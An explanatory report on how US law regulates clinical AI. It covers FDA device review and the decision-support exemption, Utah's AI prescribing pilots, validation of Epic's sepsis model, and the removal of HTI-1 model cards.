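Federal law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act took some clinical decision support out of that definition. (Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about a patient.) According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, software must meet four conditions to qualify:

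1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

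The fracture tool analyses X-rays, so it is a device. The hospital's chatbot is also one if it recommends treatments to patients, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software for patients. An alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device because staff have too little time to check the basis for its warning. But a program that warns a doctor about an interaction between two drugs, or ranks the treatments for a patient's arthritis, can meet all four conditions and stay outside review. Small differences can matter, since one blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern.

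The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one answer instead of a list of options (FDA Law Blog, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). In January 2026, the agency said it would not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program can therefore recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history without FDA review.

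Time pressure still affects whether a program can benefit from the new policy. One that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. However, at a March town hall, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that some recommendations about harm within 24 hours could still qualify. The same official said that a tool built on a large language model may meet the fourth condition if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Such a review could be difficult in practice, because a language model can give a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it produced the answer.

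Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chair of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions that Congress had not written into law and held back useful tools, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The National Law Review notes that the FDA had defended some of the criticized positions as recently as January 2025, when it rejected a petition against them.

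The main weakness of the exemption is that companies decide for themselves whether it covers their products. A company can ask the FDA for an opinion, but it doesn't have to tell the agency that it considers its product exempt. As a result, nobody knows how many exempt tools hospitals use or how well those tools work.

### Three routes to market

| Route | When a company uses it | What it must show | Usual evidence for AI |
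|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, called a predicate, is already legally on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent": it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective | Accuracy on stored cases, and sometimes a study of clinicians working with and without the tool |
| De Novo | The device is new but poses low or moderate risk | General rules, plus special ones for this type of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | Similar tests, more often with clinical data |
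| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | The device itself is reasonably safe and effective | Usually clinical trials |

A device authorised through De Novo can serve as the predicate for later products, so other companies making similar devices can use the 510(k) route.

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A year earlier it had 1,451, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The true number may be higher, because the agency relies partly on public summaries to identify AI devices.

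Nearly all AI medical devices on the FDA's list took the 510(k) route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 clearances among the 1,247 devices on an earlier version of the list, or 96%. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 84 out of 86, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The other two devices, for classifying neurological conditions and assessing burns, went through De Novo.

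### A change control plan for the fracture tool

A company that significantly changes a device normally needs a new FDA review. This rule is a poor fit for AI because developers may want to retrain a model several times a year. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves future changes together with the original product, so the company can make them without another application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. Companies can use these plans on all three routes, and the FDA accepted the first ones in 2020, before Congress expressly authorised them.

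A plan describes the changes, sets out how the company will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. The plan for the fracture tool might look like this (the numbers are imaginary):

| Planned change | Test it must pass | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model on new X-rays | Finds at least 94% of adult fractures and 80% of children's, with false alarms on at most 10% of healthy X-rays | Hospitals keep the current version |
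| Accept images from a new make of X-ray machine | Meets the same limits on images from that machine | The tool keeps rejecting those images |
| Run on faster computers | Gives identical results on 5,000 stored X-rays | The company doesn't move the tool |

The plan would not cover training the tool to find tumours or letting it work without a radiologist. These changes would give it a new purpose, so the company would have to apply again.

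Suppose the company retrains the tool because it misses 30% of children's fractures. It tests the new version on 3,000 X-rays that it kept out of training: 900 with adult fractures, 100 with children's and 2,000 with none. The new version finds 855 adult fractures (95%) and 85 children's (85%), which are both passes. But it also raises a false alarm on 230 of the healthy X-rays:

230 / 2,000 = 11.5%

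The limit is 10%, so the company can't release this version under the plan, even though it is much better for children. The company records the failure and can retrain the model, preferably testing the next version on new images. If it kept adjusting the model until it passed on the same 3,000 images, it might only be fitting the model to them. The company could also apply to the FDA for permission to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed fractures.

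The result for children is also uncertain. With 100 fractures, the 95% confidence interval around 85% runs from about 78% to 92%, so the true figure could be below the 80% limit. A stricter plan would require the whole interval to be above 80%, which would take about 200 children's fractures for a tool that scored 85%. The protection a plan gives therefore depends on details like these, which the company proposes and the FDA reviews.

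Such plans are still uncommon. Innolitics found references to them in 12 of the 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026.

### Duties after release

FDA regulations require manufacturers to keep records of complaints and investigate possible failures. A manufacturer must report to the agency within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm.

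Hospitals have narrower reporting duties than manufacturers. A hospital has ten working days to report a device-related death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a device-related serious injury to the manufacturer. It doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, and individual doctors report voluntarily.

Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within ten working days, and the agency can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. A software recall is often just an update, and the hospital keeps using the product.

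These rules work best when a device visibly breaks. If the fracture tool misses a broken hip and the radiologist misses it too, the patient may come back in pain two weeks later. The hospital will probably record a missed diagnosis, and nobody may check what the software marked. The tool may also have worked as its maker promised, since one that finds 95% of fractures misses one in twenty. Veterans' hospitals had the same difficulty with chat tools.

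### What studies have found about validation and recalls

In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices and found none for 226 of them, or 43%. Researchers had tested 148 devices prospectively (on new patients as they came in) and only 22 in randomised trials.

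*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, or about 6%, in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. These early recalls suggest that testing before release missed faults that soon appeared in use. But the study can't show how many patients those faults harmed, and devices without recalls may have unnoticed faults.

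Adverse-event reports provide even less information. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023, and found that a handful of products accounted for almost all of the reports. The other devices probably made mistakes that were not reported. The reporting system was designed for events such as a broken part, and it has no good way to record that a model has gradually become less accurate or works worse for one group of patients.

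A company may have tested its device without publishing a study. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the FDA says that the devices on its list have passed a review of their overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies had a suitable range of patients. But the agency publishes only summaries, and Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* notes that these omit most of what companies submit. Some of the 226 devices may therefore have good clinical studies in the agency's files, but a hospital comparing two fracture tools can't see them. The FDA could reduce this problem by publishing more of what companies submit, without requiring new tests.

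But some of the evidence does not exist. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA acknowledged in 2025 that many AI devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests are not designed to predict how a device behaves in everyday use. If nobody has measured how well a tool works after two years on a hospital's own patients, the hospital could not learn this from published files.

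### Generative AI and measuring performance in use

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper shows what officials are considering, but the FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance, even in draft form, and does not change policy.

Under the FDA's discussion paper, risk would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, but telling a patient how to adjust their insulin carries a lot, even though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. Software that sent every patient to the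 emergency department would count as a failure.

Nobody can test every conversation that a chatbot might have. The FDA therefore suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with exams, supervised practice and continued checks:

1. **Benchmarks.** The company tests the finished product on up to ten kinds of ability, such as recognising emergencies, calculating doses, and resisting attempts to push it into subjects it isn't meant to handle.
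2. **Clinical confirmation.** The company tries the product in more realistic conditions. It could use past cases, run the software silently beside normal care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases, or run a study on new patients. Riskier products would need stronger evidence.
3. **Monitoring.** After release, the company repeats the benchmarks, has clinicians review samples of real conversations, and looks for changes in performance.

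The most consequential proposal is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly supports this. It argues that a pre-release study tests only one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also welcomed the attention to monitoring, but she told MedTech Dive that current standards are looser than they should be. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but said that in her experience "that's not always happening".

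Monitoring also matters because many of these products use another company's model. If a developer like OpenAI updates that model, a medical chatbot could change without its maker doing anything. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including commitments to announce updates. The device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). By the end of the consultation in October, the agency had received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

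It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not. But in December 2025 the agency cleared a product from UpDoc, which describes it as the first cleared device with a language model that talks to patients. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* explains that the model collects information about blood sugar and meals, while the software follows a doctor's rules for insulin doses. Both accounts could be right if the FDA doesn't count a device as generative AI when its language model only handles the conversation.

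Some companies can also release products before any FDA review. A pilot programme called TEMPO exempts participants from authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone using an AI voice.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah has gone further than the FDA in letting AI make medical decisions. The state can temporarily relax its own rules for a company that agrees to test a product under supervision, and it has approved two pilots of AI that prescribes drugs.

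#### Renewing prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Patients confirm they are in Utah and share a selfie and photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). A chatbot then asks about their symptoms, other medicines and medical history. If the chatbot does not renew the prescription, the patient can talk to a doctor by video for free. The pilot excludes new diagnoses, higher-risk drugs and drugs that need regular laboratory tests, according to Medical Economics (2026).

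In Utah's pilot program for AI prescription renewals, physicians review the AI's decisions before they take effect for the first 250 patients and after they take effect for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

Before the launch, Doctronic's data showed that its AI matched doctors' decisions more than 99% of the time. The results from the first five months were less impressive. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Human Progress cites a more flattering figure from the same review: in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of two physicians agreed. If two physicians reviewed every case and the 91% covers all their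 reviews, both agreed in:

2 × 91% − 97% = 85% of cases

At least one physician therefore objected to about 15% of the renewals the AI recommended. Doctors often disagree, so these renewals were not necessarily dangerous. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the state's independent review should be more informative.

The AI seems to have been cautious. Physicians judged the referral unnecessary in 31% of their reviews of cases it had passed to a doctor. That is a reasonable fault in a new system, although unnecessary referrals reduce the time it saves.

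The Utah Academy of Family Physicians said it had "significant concerns" about the pilot's safeguards, and Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "a dangerous first step", according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company replies that patients who can't get a renewal in time may go without their medicine. A fair test would therefore compare the AI's mistakes with the harm from missed doses as well as with a careful doctor's decisions.

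#### Issuing new prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 a second pilot began, in which AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Oversight loosens in stages:

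| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. If they find none in 500 cases, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne creams, because a poor choice usually does little harm and the patient can stop using the cream. The same schedule would be much too short for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

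#### Federal law

Utah can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, but it can't exempt a company from federal device law. Both systems appear to meet the definition of a device. They make treatment decisions, and once the physicians reduce their oversight, no professional reviews each recommendation before the patient gets the drug, so the decision-support exemption would not apply.

Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an article on whether Doctronic's system should go through FDA review. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that the agency could regulate such systems, because its examples include AI that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection. But the discussion paper doesn't settle which products are devices, and the agency can decide not to enforce its rules. The state's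 permission therefore doesn't assure the companies that the FDA won't intervene.

### Whether FDA review asks for too much or too little

Companies say that uncertain or excessive review keeps useful tools from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly designed regulatory system for generative AI could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Innolitics says the cost of studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Delay can also harm patients, because a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night might miss fewer fractures with an imperfect tool than with none.

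The argument that FDA review holds back AI devices is stronger for generative AI than for imaging. The FDA authorises more than 80 AI devices a quarter, so its review can't be stopping most ordinary imaging tools. But the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that many companies are limiting their generative AI to administrative tools until the FDA explains what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Clearer rules would help these companies even if the rules were strict.

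The opposite complaint is that the 510(k) route tests too little. A company has to show that its device is equivalent to an older one, called the predicate, which may have been cleared by comparison with a still older device. Suppose the FDA accepted each new fracture-detection tool as equivalent if its detection rate was no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. If the original tool found 95% of fractures, the fifth generation after it could find only 85%. This is a worst case, and reviewers can refuse a poor predicate or ask for clinical data. Comparison with a predicate also provides little evidence of whether the older device ever helped patients.

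Defenders can reply that a large test on well-chosen X-rays is good evidence of accuracy, and that a randomised trial for every update would take longer than the update stayed in use. This argument seems right for small changes to an imaging tool, but it is less convincing for a tool's first release, because accuracy on stored images doesn't show whether radiologists make better decisions with the tool.

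The FDA's idea of collecting less evidence before a device's release and more afterwards could address both complaints, but it would rely on monitoring after release, the weakest part of the system. Adverse-event reports miss most of the errors that AI is likely to make, and hospitals often can't tell whether software contributed to a bad outcome. The agency could make the change safer by requiring companies to measure accuracy in use and publish the results before it accepts weaker evidence for release.

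## Prediction tools in hospital record systems

The patient record software in US hospitals often includes prediction tools. These tools use data that staff have already entered, such as a patient's pulse and blood results, to estimate risks, for example the risk that the patient will be back in hospital within a month. Many of them fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required companies that sell this software to tell hospitals how their prediction tools work and how well they performed in tests, but the government has decided to drop that requirement from 28 December 2026.

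### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage a patient's organs. It accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large maker of record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

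Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2021). They compared the model's scores with the recorded outcomes of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or nearly 7%.

At the alert level the researchers examined, the model's sensitivity was 33%, meaning that it flagged a third of the patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,709. Its specificity was 83%, so it wrongly flagged 17% of the patients who did not have sepsis. In 1,000 stays, about 66 patients would have sepsis and 934 would not:

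correct alerts = 66 × 0.33 ≈ 22

false alerts = 934 × 0.17 ≈ 159

share of alerts that are right = 22 / (22 + 159) ≈ 12%

Most alerts were false because for every 66 patients with sepsis, there were 934 without it. A small error rate in the larger group can produce more alerts than a high detection rate in the smaller one. If a model caught every case but still wrongly flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis, only about 29% of its alerts would be correct.

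The model found few sepsis cases that doctors had overlooked. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly. Finding more of these cases could have made the alert worth having, even though it was wrong seven times in eight, if checking a patient took a minute.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from its own tests, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, so random guessing would get 0.5. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital should do before it uses the model. That may be fair, but it also means that a hospital could not rely on Epic's figures without doing that tuning.

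### What later studies found

Other outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order may add no new information.

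Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest outside test so far, which followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. All four had retrained the model before using it. Both versions scored the same patients, and the second did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

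To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert level at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Their results imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 visits, counting each flagged patient once:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 165 | 13% |
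| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 109 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 35 | 21 | 63 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 18 | 11 | 43 | 20% |

When the first version was set to catch the same 60%, between 7% and 14% of its flags were correct. The new model is better, though most of its alerts are still false. It can also create more work for staff than the table indicates, because it recalculates its score every 15 minutes. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

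The 60% figure also somewhat overstates how many sepsis cases the model catches. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there (60% of the remaining 70%). Doctors may need less help with patients who arrive obviously ill, but a hospital that expects a warning for every sepsis patient should know about this gap.

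The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan used Emory's setting, it would miss many more cases, which is a strong reason to test a tool locally before relying on its alerts. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

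### What the 2023 rule required

In December 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services finalised a rule known as HTI-1, issued by its Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the standards for certified record software. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so companies that want to sell to hospitals effectively need certification. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

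From January 2025 a company that supplied a prediction tool as part of certified software had to show users 31 pieces of information about it, often called a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the removal, groups them by subject. A hospital considering a sepsis tool could have used them like this:

| Information | What the hospital could check |
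|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | Whether anyone involved gains from more alerts or more treatment |
| Intended use and patients | Whether the tool is meant for children, or only for adults |
| Known risks and limits | Whether scores are unreliable before the first blood count |
| Data behind the tool | Whether antibiotic orders are a clue, and whose records the model learned from |
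| Validation | Whether anyone other than the developer has tested the tool, and where |
| Performance | How many cases the tool misses and how many alerts are false |
| Maintenance and monitoring | When the developer will test or retrain the model again |

Companies also had to practise risk management, which meant analysing and reducing risks in areas such as accuracy, fairness, safety and privacy, setting policies for managing the data behind the tool, and publishing a summary of what they did.

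HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy. A company could comply by reporting on the card that 12% of its tool's alerts were right, or that no outsider had tested the tool. The rule addressed the narrower problem that hospitals often could not get this information before buying. It did not require hospitals to read the card or act on it.

### The hospital's duty to look for bias

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, puts a duty on hospitals themselves. It prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include almost every US hospital. The department applied it to decision tools in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on 6 May 2024.

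Since May 2025 hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which tools use race, sex or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools lead to discrimination. The duty covers paper charts and simple formulas as well as AI. A hospital with the sepsis tool might ask Epic what the inputs are, then compare how many cases the tool misses among older and younger patients, or Black and white ones. Wong and colleagues made similar comparisons for the tool's second version. They found that accuracy varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group, and they saw no major sign that the tool was worse for patients because of their age, sex, race or ethnicity.

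A hospital that checks only the list of inputs could easily miss a biased tool. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that chose patients for extra care. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost, and because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated how ill the Black patients were. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool.

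The duty is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the department's June 2026 Federal Register notice confirms that the other provisions remain in effect. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not end the duty either, because the duty is based on the 2010 statute. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* describes the rule as only partly a response to that order.

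Whether a hospital has made a reasonable effort depends partly on its size and resources, and on what the developer has told it about the tool. The developer's information made the anti-discrimination rule and HTI-1 work together, since a model card was an obvious place for a hospital to find a tool's inputs and any fairness tests.

### Whether hospitals test their tools

The best national evidence is *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those used models from the company that supplied their record system.

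Among hospitals with predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. About a quarter of all US hospitals (39% of the 65% with models) were therefore using models without having reported a local test of accuracy. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models.

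These are hospitals' own reports, and a "test" could mean anything from a careful study to a quick check. The survey predates both the model cards and the duty to look for bias, so practice may have improved since. It is weaker evidence about monitoring than about testing, because a hospital that tested a tool once may never have checked it again.

Besides the expense, small hospitals may have too few patients to test a tool precisely. Suppose a rural hospital admits 500 patients a year and 20 of them develop sepsis. If the tool flags 12 of the 20, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. After a year of testing, the hospital still could not tell whether the tool was poor or fairly good. It could pool its results with similar hospitals or rely on someone else's tests. The hospitals least able to test a tool themselves therefore have the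 most to gain from a developer's information, provided the developer tested the tool on patients like theirs.

### The removal of the model cards

In December 2025, the department proposed abolishing the model cards in a rule known as HTI-5. ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. It ends the duties to show the 31 pieces of information and to practise risk management, though these requirements technically remain in force until 28 December.

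HTI-5 covers much more than AI. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule removes 14 of the 60 certification requirements and revises seven. ONC had proposed removing 34, according to Covington (2026), so it dropped much of its plan but kept the part about model cards.

#### The case for removing them

ONC mainly argues that the cards did not help. It says clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients, and that the work of producing them discouraged investment. Reed Smith noted that, at the proposal stage, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. ONC also argues that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule, so record certification need not cover it too. Tom Keane, who heads ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the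 ceiling".

The department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Those figures cover the whole rule, not just the model cards. The EHR Association (2026), the record companies' trade group, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, but its statement did not mention the cards. AHA (2026), which represents hospitals, had applauded many of the proposal's steps to remove regulatory barriers.

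#### The reply

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that ONC was focusing on the wrong readers. A nurse on a night shift has no time to study how a model was validated, but the committee that decides whether to buy the tool does, as do the staff who investigate when something goes wrong.

This reply seems right. How often clinicians open a card at the bedside is a poor measure of its value to a purchasing committee. The cards had also existed for less than two years, a short time in which to show a benefit to patients. Still, their defenders have not shown that the cards led hospitals to choose better tools, and a requirement that costs money eventually needs some such evidence.

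ONC's argument about other regulators is weaker. The FDA treats an urgent sepsis alarm as a device, but many other tools in record systems, such as some that predict readmission, can fall outside its review. The anti-discrimination rule deals with unequal treatment, so it would not help with a tool that was equally inaccurate for everyone. Under that rule, hospitals are also expected to make reasonable efforts to identify risky tools, which they will now have to do without guaranteed information from the developer.

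Nonalgorithmic compares the change with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The government did check the companies in that pilot, and sent demands for compliance to four of the six companies in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Approving treatments differs from predicting sepsis, but in both cases someone has to compare the software's output with a clinician's judgement or the patient's outcome to know how often it is wrong.

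Hospitals can still demand the same information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to ask for all 31 items when they buy a tool and whenever the developer updates the model. Companies that have already written the cards might supply them at little extra cost. A large health system can probably insist on getting the information, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people who know what to ask for.
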